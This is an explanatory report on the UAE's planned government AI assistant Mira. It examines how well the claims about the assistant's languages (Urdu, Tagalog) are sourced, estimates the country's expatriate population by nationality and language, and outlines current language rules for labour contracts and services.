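# Language support in Mira, the UAE's planned government AI assistant, and the country's expatriate population

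## What is Mira, and what has the UAE government announced?

Mira (ميرة in Arabic, and sometimes "Meera" in Pakistani reports) is an AI assistant that the federal government of the United Arab Emirates plans to open to the public in stages from March 2027. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, including Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and most of its residents are foreigners. The government wants Mira to become the one place where people request federal services, and to do the paperwork as well as explain it. No member of the public has used Mira yet, so officials' statements about its speed, reach and languages describe plans.

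### The launch

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's vice president and prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, presented Mira on 23 November 2026 at Expo City Dubai to an audience he put at 1,000 senior federal officials. The fullest account of the day, Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), gives the system the English label "UAE Government concierge agent".

Sheikh Mohammed described Mira in a post on X, which the Emirati news site 24.ae reprinted in full in *الإمارات تطلق "ميرة".. مساعداً حكومياً بالذكاء الاصطناعي ينجز المعاملات بالمحادثة*. Mira is to be a single interface for all government services, an AI personal assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. Users will tell it what they need in simple words, and it will carry out the request. According to the post, Mira will also coordinate with every agency involved, identify the user, supply their official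 documents and work around the clock.

The post gives five examples of users: a parent asking how a child is doing at a government school, a patient tracking appointments and talking to a doctor by phone, an investor renewing contracts, a pensioner asking about a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card. The parent, the patient or the investor could be a foreigner, but the only example that mentions legal status is about a citizen. None of the five is about a foreign employee renewing the right to live and work in the country.

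Saseendran reported more detail from two Ministry of Cabinet Affairs officials in the Gulf News article *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister, described Mira as the first government assistant designed to work for all citizens and residents. Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister, said people will not have to remember which agency provides a service or work out what that agency requires, because Mira will draw on information the government already holds and prepare the documents for them. He said they will also be able to do this in their own languages.

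### What "agentic AI" means

The UAE already has a government chatbot, U-Ask, which answers questions about public services. Mira is supposed to act on the answers too. Officials call this agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a task in several steps using other computer systems.

If a resident writes that their identity card is about to expire, an ordinary chatbot replies with a list of documents and a link to a form. An agentic system checks the expiry date in the identity authority's records, fills in the application with the details on file, shows it to the resident for approval, collects the fee and submits it. This example is hypothetical and does not describe Mira's design, but Al Bayan reported a similar sequence for Mira, which is to identify the right service and then help complete its steps. These include reviewing data, confirming requests and completing the transaction, in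 line with each service's requirements.

That description leaves unclear whether the user or the software reviews the data and confirms the request. For someone who cannot read the form, this is the step where a mistake would go unnoticed. The reference to each service's requirements also limits what Mira can do. If a service now requires an in-person visit or an official's decision, a better conversation does not remove that requirement unless the agency also changes its procedure.

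The government has at times used "agentic" in a stronger sense. In April 2026 the state news agency WAM described agentic AI as systems "capable of autonomous decision-making and execution", in a text that Sharjah 24 published as *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026). That description could cover deciding whether to grant an application, but what officials showed in November was almost entirely submitting applications on people's behalf.

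### The timetable and the first services

Mira's first services are due in March 2027. Saseendran and 24.ae both list them as residency, identity documents, passport renewal, education and health. The government will then add services in phases and aims to make all federal services available through Mira by the end of 2027, about nine months after the first group.

Several of the terms in this plan have exact meanings in the UAE, and the differences between them decide who can ask for what.

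- A work permit is the labour ministry's permission for a named worker to work for a named employer.
- A residency permit is the immigration authority's permission for a foreigner to live in the UAE, and it often depends on a job or a relative. In everyday speech people tend to call it a visa.
- An Emirates ID is the identity card that citizens and foreign residents alike must hold.
- UAE Pass is the national digital identity, with which people log in to government services and sign documents.
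- MoHRE, the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation, issues work permits and registers employment contracts. ("Emiratisation" is the policy of bringing more citizens into private-sector jobs.)
- ICP, the federal authority for identity, citizenship, customs and port security, handles Emirates IDs, UAE passports and most residency permits.

ICP is therefore largely responsible for three of the five areas on the official list (residency, identity documents and passports). UAE Pass is the most likely way for Mira to identify users, though that is an inference from what UAE Pass already does.

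*UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services*, from TAG 91.1, a Dubai radio station with a Filipino audience, gives the most specific account of what each ministry promised. Mira is to answer queries about identity cards and help complete the documentation within 24 hours. Parents will be able to see test scores and absences and book a meeting with a teacher. Patients will be able to follow up on appointments and test results. The station reported that passport renewal will take two minutes instead of five, and one step instead of four.

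The station also specified that this means Emirati passports. The UAE cannot renew foreign passports, so this item on the list doesn't help the foreign residents who make up most of the population. Residency and identity documents are the items that matter to nearly all of them.

Work permits are not on the list of first services that Saseendran and 24.ae reported, but MoHRE had a part in the launch. According to TAG 91.1, Mira will assist "each business owner" with work permits, employee contracts, renewals, Emiratisation targets and bonuses. 24.ae put the labour minister's remarks under a heading about saving time for business. Both accounts present the employer as the user. It is unclear whether employees will be able to ask Mira about their own permits or contracts, and whether any of this will be ready in March.

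One set of figures from the launch could easily be mistaken for a test of Mira. Sultan Al Jaber, the minister of industry and advanced technology, said that the ministry had merged 15 services for industrial investors into one, cut the time for some transactions from five days to five minutes, and reduced the number of boxes an applicant must fill in from 275 to zero. Preparing an application for an exemption now takes one minute instead of 15, and the ministry's staff save about 14,600 working hours a year. In 24.ae's fuller version, Al Jaber said the work began with consulting investors, dropping requirements and simplifying procedures. Much of the gain may therefore come from asking applicants for less, which a ministry can do without an AI assistant. The figures also concern factory owners, a small and well-advised group of users. They show that a UAE ministry can greatly shorten a procedure,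 but they are not evidence of how Mira will perform for a driver or a cleaner.

### The Cabinet's orders of 25 November

Two days after the launch, Sheikh Mohammed chaired a Cabinet meeting that reviewed the plan for introducing Mira. English reports, including TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed directs task force to 'accelerate work' on AI assistant*, mention an order to form a single task force. The Arabic original, printed in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), refers to executive task forces, in the plural, to speed up work on the assistant.

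At the same meeting, the Cabinet also told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira on timelines it approves, and this second instruction probably matters more. An assistant of this kind can complete a transaction only if the agency's system accepts it, so meeting the end-of-2027 date depends on dozens of separate connections, each with its own databases and rules. Cabinet deadlines give agencies a reason to build these connections. Sheikh Mohammed's posts do not include the timelines, so outsiders cannot yet tell which agency is due to connect first.

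The Cabinet also adopted a government-wide strategy for agentic AI and a national platform with the name FedAI. Sheikh Mohammed described FedAI as a unified, secure and sovereign infrastructure for developing and running such systems. "Sovereign" in this setting usually means that a state keeps the computing and the data under its own control. (Readers who compare reports will find "assistive AI" in some of them, TAG 91.1's included. The Arabic term translates literally as "assistant AI", and the government's own English for it is "agentic AI".)

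In the headline of Al Ittihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026), the Cabinet adopts Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for UAE government services. The same phrase appears in Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي*, which suggests that both outlets took it from an official text. If the government meant "exclusive" literally, Mira would replace the existing apps and websites, and perhaps the counters too, and a person whom Mira failed to understand would have no other way to get services. However, Sheikh Mohammed refers in his posts to "one interface" and gives no date for closing anything. The safer reading for now is that Mira will be the main way to use government services and that the future of the other channels is undecided.

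### The 50% target

Mira is part of a larger programme announced seven months earlier. On 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced that the UAE would move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In October, he outlined a new direction for public services. In November, Al Gergawi presented Mira as one product of the national committee in charge of the programme, which Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, another vice president, oversees.

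Counted from April 2026, the two years end in April 2028. Al Gergawi again spoke of two years at the launch in November, which makes the date slightly uncertain, but the earlier deadline is the natural reading. The quantity is less clear than the date, because sectors, services and operations are different kinds of things, and half of all three together has no obvious meaning. The percentage also wouldn't show whether a ministry had converted its busiest service or only many small ones.

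The government has promised that people will be able to reach every federal service through Mira by the end of 2027. Its separate target is for agentic AI to run half of the government's work by April 2028. Even if the government meets both dates, officials will still process some of the services people request through Mira much as they do today. A quick and fluent conversation with Mira will therefore not guarantee a quick decision.

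Since the Cabinet meeting, the government has mainly announced who will help build and staff the programme. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan) reported on 27 November that 17 partners had joined the effort to reach the 50% target. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata) described partnerships with nine technology companies that will help train more than 80,000 government employees in agentic AI.

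### Federal services and the emirates' own apps

The Cabinet's order of 25 November applies to federal bodies, so "all government services" does not include the services run by each emirate's own government. *Mira is a milestone* (Bin Bishr, 2026), a comment article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, gives figures for the two largest local apps: Abu Dhabi's Tamm brings together more than 1,200 services and DubaiNow more than 380. People use them for tasks such as paying bills and renewing vehicle registrations. Unless the emirates choose to connect these systems to Mira, a Dubai resident could renew an Emirates ID through Mira in 2027 but still need another app, in whatever languages it offers, to renew a car's registration.

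## What has been said about Mira's languages, and how firm is the report about Urdu?

UAE officials have promised that people will be able to use Mira in their own languages, but they have not named any of those languages in the statements reported so far. The claim that Urdu will be included comes from a short article on a Pakistani news site, which gives no source for it. The claim may well be right, since Urdu is an obvious choice for the UAE, but it has much weaker support than the general promise.

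### Sheikh Mohammed's two statements

The vaguest statement comes from the most senior source, Sheikh Mohammed. In the launch post of 23 November, which Al Bayan printed in full, he wrote that a user can talk to the assistant "بلغته البسيطة" (*bi-lughatihi al-basita*), literally "in his simple language". *Lugha* is the ordinary Arabic word for a language such as Urdu or Tagalog, but like the English word, it can also mean a manner of speaking, as in "legal language". The adjective "simple" suggests that he meant a manner of speaking, because people contrast simple language with official language, and it would be odd to call Urdu or English simple. The phrase most naturally means that users won't need to know the official name of a service or the terms on its form.

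Others who described Mira in Arabic used similar phrases. 24.ae wrote of a simple conversation in users' "natural language", the standard computing term for ordinary human sentences as opposed to commands and menus. Al Bayan collected reactions on the evening of the launch. El-Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, spoke of a person requesting a service in their everyday language (اليومية). Saleh Al Hamouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, spoke of their usual language (المعتادة), and contrasted this with searching for the right agency, switching between apps and filling in forms. Neither man speaks for the Mira project, but both seem to have understood the promise to be about plain speech, and neither mentioned foreign languages.

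Sheikh Mohammed's post alone doesn't commit the government to adding any language. It promises the assistant to every citizen, resident and visitor, and a great many residents and visitors speak no Arabic, which gives some support to a wider reading. But Arabic and English together would reach a good part of that audience, and U-Ask already had both.

Sheikh Mohammed returned to the subject after the Cabinet meeting of 25 November. In the English version that TAG 91.1 published, users "can speak to the government in their own language" and reach services "using their own words". This statement is only slightly more encouraging than the launch post. To an English reader, "their own language" sounds like a promise to Urdu and Tagalog speakers, but an Arabic phrase much like the one in the launch post could produce the same translation, and "their own words" fits plain speech at least as well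 as it fits other languages.

### What Gulf News reported from the launch

The clearest official promise comes from a lower level of government. Saseendran's Gulf News report on the talk by assistant minister Mohamed bin Taliah has a section headed "Breaking language barriers", which promises that customers will be able to communicate with the government "in their own languages" and explain what they need in their preferred language.

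The plain-speech reading doesn't fit this passage. Few people would call an Arabic speaker's trouble understanding official Arabic a language barrier, and a "preferred" language implies a choice between at least two. If the passage reflects what bin Taliah told the audience, the government has promised a multilingual service.

That "if" is needed because the passage is an unattributed paraphrase. It directly follows Saseendran's account of the talk, so bin Taliah is the most likely source, but the exact wording may be the reporter's. It is also unclear how many languages Mira will offer. Choosing a preferred language could mean choosing from two or from 50, and someone whose first language is Pashto might have to settle for Urdu or English.

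### The reports that name languages

Two outlets said more about Mira's languages than the officials did. On the day of the launch, TAG 91.1 reported that Mira will communicate in "a host of languages, including English, Arabic and Tagalog". Early the next morning, Ali (2026), in *UAE to launch Urdu-speaking AI assistant Meera for government services in March*, reported on the website Pakistan Times that Urdu will be among the supported languages. Neither outlet attributed its list to anyone.

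Ali's article is only a few sentences long. It attributes the March date, the access to school records and the contact with doctors to unnamed officials, but gives no source for what it says about Urdu. The details about schools and doctors match examples that Sheikh Mohammed had already posted publicly. Nothing in the article suggests that Ali had heard from an official other reporters had not.

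Express News (2026), another Pakistani outlet, covered the launch in Urdu about 20 minutes before Pakistan Times. Its report, based on an unnamed foreign news agency, is fuller than the Pakistan Times report and includes Al Gergawi's remarks, the first services and the end-of-2027 target, but it does not mention Urdu or any other language.

An editor writing in Urdu for Pakistani readers would have had good reason to print the news about Urdu, so the agency's report probably did not contain it. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because Express News also left out the promise about people's "own languages", which Gulf News had published the day before. The whole subject of languages may have been cut as the story passed from Dubai to Karachi.

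Madhyamam is an Indian newspaper in Malayalam, the language of Kerala, a state that has sent workers to the Gulf for decades. The summary under the headline of its article *UAE to Launch 'Mira' AI Assistant for Government Services in March 2027* promises a system in which customers can communicate in their own language. The summary does not name Malayalam, and Gulf News reported the same general promise.

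A Filipino station in Dubai reported Tagalog as one of Mira's languages, and a Pakistani website reported Urdu. Officials may have mentioned or demonstrated a long list of languages at the launch, from which each outlet picked the one its audience would care about. Or they may have spoken only of people's "own languages", and each outlet filled in its audience's language. Express News does not mention Urdu, which fits the second explanation better. But TAG 91.1's report includes details from several ministers' presentations, such as the number of steps in a passport renewal, so its reporter had evidently followed the event closely and may have heard Tagalog mentioned there. The Tagalog claim is therefore slightly better supported than the Urdu one, although it too lacks a named source.

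The government does not appear to have published an official list of Mira's languages, which would settle the matter, but Emirati public bodies have named the languages of earlier systems. Khaleej Times reported that U-Ask worked in Arabic and English when the government launched it. *Meet Saeed, your new AI spokesperson for Dubai Municipality* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that the municipality introduced Saeed in June 2026 and listed its languages as Arabic, English, Urdu and Chinese. Saeed makes the report about Mira more believable, because it shows that a public body in the UAE had chosen Urdu as one of just four languages only five months earlier. But Dubai Municipality is not part of the federal government, and its choice does not bind the people building Mira. Saeed's list also leaves out Tagalog, Hindi and Malayalam, so a multilingual Emirati assistant may still lack the languages of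 several large communities.

The Urdu claim is also technically plausible. Current general-purpose AI models can read and write Urdu, so if the government builds Mira on one of them, Mira will probably be able to hold some sort of conversation in Urdu even if nobody planned it. "Supports Urdu" could mean only that, or it could mean that the government has tested Mira on Urdu requests, will correct its mistakes and will accept responsibility for what it submits. Only an official commitment could establish the second, and Ali's article does not report one.

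### Understanding a language, replying in it and issuing documents in it

Even a confirmed list of languages would not settle what Mira can do in each one, because supporting a language can mean three different things. Suppose a Pakistani driver writes to Mira in Urdu that his residency permit is about to expire. Mira might understand the message but answer in English. It might answer in Urdu but show him an Arabic application to approve. Or it might conduct the whole transaction in Urdu, accepting a marriage certificate written in Urdu and giving him an Urdu version of everything he signs or receives.

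An AI model can do much of the work of understanding and replying. Documents are harder because each agency and the law decide which languages to accept. A ministry that now requires certified Arabic translations would have to change its rules before it could accept an Urdu certificate, however well Mira could read it.

The statements so far cover these abilities very unevenly:

| Statement | Understanding the user | Replying to the user | Documents |
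|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Mohammed, 23 November (Al Bayan) | Yes, in "simple language" | Mira answers enquiries; language not stated | Mira supplies official documents; language not stated |
| Sheikh Mohammed, 25 November (TAG 91.1) | Yes, in "their own language" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Report of bin Taliah's talk (Saseendran) | Yes, in a "preferred language" | Implied by "communicate" | Mira prepares documents; language not stated |
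| Launch report (TAG 91.1) | Implied | Yes, in English, Arabic, Tagalog and others | Mira helps complete identity paperwork; language not stated |
| Pakistani report (Ali) | Implied for Urdu | Implied for Urdu | Not stated |

Everyone in these accounts promises or implies that Mira will understand the user's language. It is reasonable to infer from "communicate" that Mira will also reply in that language, since it would be strange for an assistant to understand Urdu but answer only in Arabic. No one promises that foreign residents will be able to submit or receive documents in their own languages. Until an official does, it is safer to assume that paperwork will stay in the languages each agency uses now.

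It is also unclear whether the promise covers speech. Ali's headline refers to an "Urdu-speaking" assistant, but the article describes only access to services in Urdu, which could be entirely in writing. The word Sheikh Mohammed used in the launch post, *al-tahadduth*, ordinarily means talking aloud, but people also use it for typed chats, like "talk" in English. The example of a patient who talks to a doctor by phone doesn't settle this, because the patient is talking to the doctor rather than to Mira.

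Handling text and handling speech are separate tasks for software. An assistant has to turn sound into text to take a spoken request, and text into sound to answer aloud. Developers build and test both abilities language by language, so an assistant can handle written Urdu well but spoken Urdu poorly or not at all. A resident who speaks Urdu but reads it with difficulty would get little from a text-only service. The launch reports do not specify which languages, if any, Mira will handle by voice.

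### Work permits in the Pakistani report

Ali's article differs from the official account on services as well as on Urdu. It describes a platform for passport, work permit, health and education services. The first services that officials listed, as reported in the UAE, include residency and identity documents, which Ali leaves out, and do not include work permits. Express News follows the official list and uses the Urdu term for residence permits, so the discrepancy is particular to Pakistan Times rather than general to Pakistani coverage.

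Ali may have treated the two kinds of permit, which usually go together for a foreign employee, as one. Or the work permits may have come from the labour ministry's part of the launch, which TAG 91.1 reported separately from the first-phase services.

Ali writes that Meera will be available in March and that the platform will bring these services together, but not that work permits will be available in March. The claim about bringing services together could still prove accurate, since the government wants every federal service on Mira by the end of 2027. But a worker in Sharjah who reads the article could easily conclude that workers will be able to renew a work permit from March by asking in Urdu. Officials have not promised this, and their remarks on work permits were about helping employers.

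### Mira, Meera and ميرة

The second letter of the Arabic name, ميرة, stands for a long "ee" sound, so English writers can spell the name "Mira" or "Meera". Gulf News writes it in lowercase, as "mira".

Some Arabic writers end Mira's name with a plain ه instead of ة, a common informal substitution that doesn't change how most people say it. A column by Mohammed Khalfan Al Sawafi in Al Bayan uses ميرة in the headline and ميره in the opening line. Madhyamam spells the name മിറ in Malayalam.

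Express News spells the name میرا in Urdu, which makes news about the assistant harder to find because the same letters also spell *mera*, the everyday Urdu word for "my". A search for the name alone will mostly return pages unrelated to the UAE, so Urdu readers will need to add the country's name or the word for "assistant".

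## Who lives in the UAE, and which languages would reach them?

About 12 million people live in the UAE, and nearly nine in ten of them are foreigners. There seems to be no official count of the languages they speak, so any estimate has to rely on nationality figures, which are also rough. On those figures, Arabic and English would reach a little over half of the population in a language they speak well. Hindi-Urdu would add roughly two million people, far more than any other language.

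### The total and the share of foreigners

The UAE's official population was 12,063,953 at the end of 2025 (Al-Washahi, 2026, *UAE population jumps nearly 30% to more than 12 million*). The Federal Competitiveness and Statistics Centre (FCSC), the national statistics office, bases this figure on administrative records, not a census. The population grew by about 770,000 in 2025 and is 64% male (Ata, *UAE population tops 12 million*).

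This total is still roughly current despite the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Christou (2026) reported in *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war* that by August Dubai had 157,000 more residents than at the start of the year.

The FCSC does not publish how many residents are citizens. The best substitute is an estimate from the research programme Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population (GLMM). *UAE- A methodology for estimating the Emirati and non-Emirati populations (2010-2022)* starts from the last official figure for citizens, 962,348 in mid-2010, then adds Emirati births and subtracts Emirati deaths for each year. That gives 1.33 million citizens and 8.96 million foreigners in mid-2022, so foreigners made up 87% of residents.

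GLMM's method ignores naturalisation and emigration, and the 2010 figure was a projection from the 2005 census. Even so, the estimated share of foreigners is fairly reliable, because citizens are a small part of the population. An error of 200,000 in the starting figure would change today's share by less than two percentage points. Extending the method to the end of 2025, at the same rate of natural increase, gives about 1.43 million citizens and 10.6 million foreigners, who make up 88% of the population.

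United Nations data give a much lower share. Migration Policy Institute's *United Arab Emirates* lists 8,157,000 immigrants in 2024, or 74% of the population. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the UN generally counts people as immigrants if they live outside their country of birth. A child born in Sharjah to Indian parents is a foreigner under UAE law but not an immigrant by that definition. Citizenship matters more than birthplace for Mira, because the child still needs a residency permit, so GLMM's estimate is the better guide.

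The share of foreigners also varies within the country. In 2016 they made up 91% of Dubai's population, 81% of Abu Dhabi's and 61% of Fujairah's, according to figures that GLMM collected.

### The largest nationalities

Embassies, foreign ministries, newspapers and the UN all give figures for particular nationalities, and these figures often differ. The first two columns below cover roughly the same period, so the differences between them come mostly from method rather than migration.

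| Nationality | Press estimates, 2013–2014 (GLMM) | UN, 2013 | Most recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 2.6 million | 2.85 million | 3.25 million (2024) to 4.34 million (2026) |
| Pakistanis | 1.2 million | 0.95 million | 1.7 to 1.9 million |
| Bangladeshis | 0.7 million | 1.09 million | about 1.2 million (2024) |
| Filipinos | 0.53 million | 0.48 million | about 0.7 million (2026) |
| Egyptians | 0.4 million | 0.71 million | about 0.4 million (2022) |
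| Nepalis | 0.3 million | not in the top five | about 0.45 million (2025) |

The first column comes from GLMM's *UAE: Estimates of population residing in the UAE by country of citizenship*, which reprints a list that the Doha business magazine BQ compiled in 2015. BQ got figures for many small communities from their embassies, but for these six it relied on earlier press reports. Its figure for Bangladeshis seems to have come from a news story about a rush for passports. The United Nations figures are higher than BQ's for Indians, Bangladeshis and Egyptians and lower for Pakistanis and Filipinos.

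India publishes the most precise figure for its people in the UAE, but the precision is misleading. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Population of Overseas Indians* gives 4,344,008 for January 2026, including 17,760 people of Indian origin who hold other passports. The ministry bases its figures on estimates by Indian diplomatic missions, according to Kashmir Life's *Nearly One Crore Indians Reside in Gulf Nations, Govt Tells Lok Sabha*. Five months earlier, the Indian government had given parliament a figure of 3,897,567, which The Week's *How many Indians live in Gulf states?* (2025) reprinted. An increase of almost 450,000 in five months would be more than half of the UAE's total population growth in 2025, so the missions probably revised their estimate. The numbers of Indian citizens in Saudi Arabia and Qatar are identical in both lists, so the missions evidently do not all update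 at once. The UN figure for 2024 is 3.25 million, about a million lower than India's January 2026 figure, according to Data For India's *Taking flight*.

The Pakistani figures are closer together. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) referred to around 1.6 million Pakistanis "working" in the country, which may leave out their families. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives more than 1.7 million. An association of overseas Pakistanis, cited in The Citizen's *Pakistan Shi'ites deported from UAE return to lost jobs, frozen savings*, puts the number at about 1.8 million, and The Week (2026) gives around 1.9 million. Recent deportations barely affect these totals. Farooqi (2026) reported in *21,951 deportations expose Pakistan’s Gulf jobs dependence* that the UAE deported 3,803 Pakistanis between 1 March and 13 July 2026.

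The recent figures for the other four nationalities are widely repeated round numbers that are hard to trace to a count.

Taken together, the most recent figures are probably too high. With 4.34 million Indians and 1.8 million Pakistanis, the six groups come to about 8.9 million. Adding 1.43 million Emiratis leaves only 1.7 million places for everyone else in the country. BQ's list had about 2.5 million people from other countries a decade ago, led by Iranians and Sri Lankans, when the population was much smaller. (BQ's own list has the same fault. It adds up to about 9.4 million people, against an official total of 8.7 million for mid-2015.)

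### Why nationality is a poor guide to language

Pakistani nationality is a poor guide to a person's first language. In Pakistan's 2023 census, only about 9% of people gave Urdu as their mother tongue, far fewer than gave Punjabi or Pashto, and fewer than gave Sindhi. Most Pakistanis learn Urdu at school, from television or at work, and use it with people from other provinces. The mix of first languages among Pakistanis in the Gulf probably leans towards Punjabi and Pashto. According to a Pakistani study described by Farooqi, workers returning from the Middle East would strain the job market particularly in Punjab and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where those two languages dominate.

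It is harder to tell which languages would reach Indians, because India has no single language that nearly everyone learns. Many in the UAE come from the south and speak Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu or Kannada, and some of them know little Hindi. Others come from the Hindi-speaking north. *Mental Health Status of Indian Migrant Workers in the United Arab Emirates*, for example, surveyed 416 workers from the northern states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. The researchers chose those two states, so the survey doesn't show how large the northern share is. Kashmir Life reported that the Indian government keeps no breakdown of this migration by state.

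Nationality is a better guide to language for some other groups. Nearly all Bangladeshis speak Bengali, although the everyday speech of Sylhet or Chittagong can differ a lot from the standard language. Egyptians speak Arabic. Most Filipinos know Filipino, the national language based on Tagalog, but many grew up with Cebuano, Ilocano or another language. Nepali is the shared language of Nepal, though many Nepalis speak it as a second language.

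### Hindi and Urdu

Hindi and Urdu share their grammar and most of their everyday words. A Pakistani and a north Indian can usually understand each other easily when discussing everyday matters such as rent or wages, so linguists often treat the spoken forms as one language, Hindi-Urdu.

Hindi and Urdu differ much more in writing than in speech. Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, which runs from right to left, and Hindi uses Devanagari, which runs from left to right. Many people can read only one of the two scripts. Latin letters are one way round this, since speakers of both languages often use them in text messages.

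Hindi and Urdu also differ in formal vocabulary, which is common in government paperwork. Urdu takes many of its official terms from Persian and Arabic, while Hindi takes many from Sanskrit. An application is usually a *darkhwast* in Urdu and an *avedan* in official Hindi. A spoken assistant that kept to everyday words could probably serve both groups with one language, but if it read out an official form, one group might not understand it.

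### Shared languages at work

People in the UAE often speak to each other in a language that is neither person's first. English is the most common choice between nationalities and in business. Hindi-Urdu plays a similar role among South Asians, including some whose first language is Pashto, Malayalam, Bengali or Nepali.

Arabic speakers and foreign workers also use a simplified form of Arabic, especially in homes, in small shops and on building sites. Linguists call it Gulf Pidgin Arabic, and J. R. Smart published an early description in 1990. Its verbs tend to keep one form regardless of subject or tense, and speakers often use the word *fi* ("there is") to mean "to be" or "to have".

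A worker can know any of these languages well enough to do a job but not to complete a residency application. Someone who has learned enough pidgin to take orders in a kitchen will not necessarily understand a question about a sponsor's obligations, and the same is true of workplace English. Linguists have mostly described how these languages work and have not counted how many people speak them well, so their research doesn't provide the percentages needed to estimate coverage.

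### How many people each added language would reach

A rough calculation is still useful, provided the guesses are visible. "Speaking a language well" here means being able to explain a problem with a permit and follow the answer. The calculation covers speech, so it leaves literacy aside, and it includes children. It rests on these assumptions:

- The population consists of 1.43 million Emiratis, 1.4 million Arabs from other countries (0.4 million of them Egyptian), 3.8 million Indians, 1.8 million Pakistanis, 1.1 million Bangladeshis, 0.7 million Filipinos, 0.45 million Nepalis and 1.4 million others. The Indian figure is midway between the UN's and India's own. The figure for other Arabs is a guess based on BQ's list.
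- All Emiratis and other Arabs speak Arabic well, and nobody else does.
- One third of the Indians, Pakistanis, Bangladeshis and Nepalis speak English well, as do 80% of the Filipinos and half of the others. These shares are guesses.
- Among those without good English, 90% of Pakistanis and half of Indians speak Hindi-Urdu well. Bangladeshis and Nepalis count as not speaking it, which is too strict.
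- The remaining Indians speak Malayalam, Telugu, Tamil or Kannada, in proportion to widely repeated estimates of about 1.06 million, 485,000, 455,000 and 337,000 speakers in the UAE. The remaining Pakistanis speak Pashto.

Hindi-Urdu would reach about 2.3 million people whom Arabic and English would miss. Two thirds of the UAE's 1.8 million Pakistanis, or 1.2 million, lack good English, and Hindi-Urdu would reach 90% of them, or 1.08 million. Two thirds of the 3.8 million Indians, or 2.53 million, also lack good English, and Hindi-Urdu would reach half of them, or 1.27 million.

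| Language added | New people reached | Running total | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic and English | – | 6.5 million | 54% |
| Hindi-Urdu | 2.3 million | 8.8 million | 73% |
| Bengali | 0.7 million | 9.5 million | 79% |
| Malayalam | 0.6 million | 10.1 million | 84% |
| Nepali | 0.3 million | 10.4 million | 86% |
| Telugu | 0.3 million | 10.7 million | 89% |
| Tamil | 0.2 million | 10.9 million | 91% |
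| Kannada | 0.2 million | 11.1 million | 92% |
| Tagalog | 0.1 million | 11.3 million | 93% |
| Pashto | 0.1 million | 11.4 million | 94% |

These estimates depend most on the share of South Asians with good English, which is also the weakest guess. If it were a half instead of a third, Arabic and English would reach 63% of the population, and adding Hindi-Urdu would reach about 1.8 million more people. If it were a fifth, Arabic and English would reach 46%, and Hindi-Urdu would add 2.8 million. Hindi-Urdu is the first language to add in every version.

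The order of the next two languages is much less certain. If there were only 0.7 million Bangladeshis, as BQ's list said, Bengali would add fewer people than Malayalam. Bengali would also drop if many Bangladeshis had learned good Hindi at work, which is quite possible.

Tagalog comes out low because the calculation counts only people who could not otherwise use the service, and it assumes that most Filipinos can already use English. Tagalog may still be a good choice for Mira, since many of the 0.7 million Filipinos might prefer it for something as important as a residency permit.

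How many people Urdu support would reach depends on whether Mira offers speech or only text. A spoken service in plain Urdu could reach most of the 2.3 million people in the Hindi-Urdu row. A written service in Urdu script would reach at most about 1.1 million Pakistanis, plus those Indians who read the script. Most of the 1.3 million Indians in that row would need text in Devanagari or Latin letters, so Mira might not serve them even if the Pakistani report about Urdu is correct.

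## In which languages do UAE government services work today?

A foreign resident who speaks neither Arabic nor English can get a good deal of help from the UAE government. MoHRE answers the phone in Urdu, publishes guides to workers' rights in Hindi, and provides job contracts with Bengali or Malayalam text beside the Arabic. Submitting an application is harder, because the law requires Arabic on labour forms and some officials who complete transactions work only in Arabic and English. Many residents therefore pay typing centres, which are licensed offices that fill in and submit government applications.

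### Arabic in the constitution and the labour law

Article 7 of *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates* makes Arabic the official language. The article does not mention other languages, so it neither requires nor forbids a ministry to use Urdu.

Article 66 of the UAE's labour law, MoHRE's *Federal Decree Law No. 33 of 2021* (2021), makes Arabic the approved language for the records, data and forms that the law requires. Employers must write contracts, instructions and circulars in Arabic and, for workers who don't speak Arabic, also in a language they understand. The two texts must match, and the Arabic text prevails if they differ.

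If a driver's contract promises a housing allowance of 500 dirhams in Urdu and 300 in Arabic, the Arabic figure is binding, though the driver can complain about the mismatch and the employer may be fined. The same rule would presumably apply to a contract that Mira displayed in Urdu. Unless the law changes, a worker could use the Urdu version to understand the contract but could not rely on it against the Arabic.

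### Job offers and contracts in eleven languages

Reports that job offers and contracts come in eleven languages are correct, although no worker receives all eleven. According to the UAE Government's *Expatriates employment in private sector*, which dates from October 2025, the documents come in Arabic and English, and MoHRE allows a third language from a list of nine: Bengali, Chinese, Dari, Hindi, Malayalam, Nepalese, Sinhalese, Tamil and Urdu. (Dari is the form of Persian spoken in Afghanistan.)

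The list dates from 2016, when a labour ministry official said the ministry had chosen the nine languages from statistics on how many workers used them, according to Gulf News' *Job contracts to be offered in 11 languages*. Tagalog is missing, perhaps because the ministry expected Filipinos to read English. The National's *UAE employment contracts now offered in 11 languages* says the arrangement also covers renewed contracts, and lists "Indian" and "Malay" among the languages, evidently meaning Hindi and Malayalam.

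The UAE Government page is unclear on whether the third language is compulsory. According to the page, the offer "must" include a third language that the worker understands, but the ministry adds one "upon the request of the worker". The difference matters because the employer prepares the offer and usually sends it to the worker's home country, where a new recruit may not know that they can ask for a third language.

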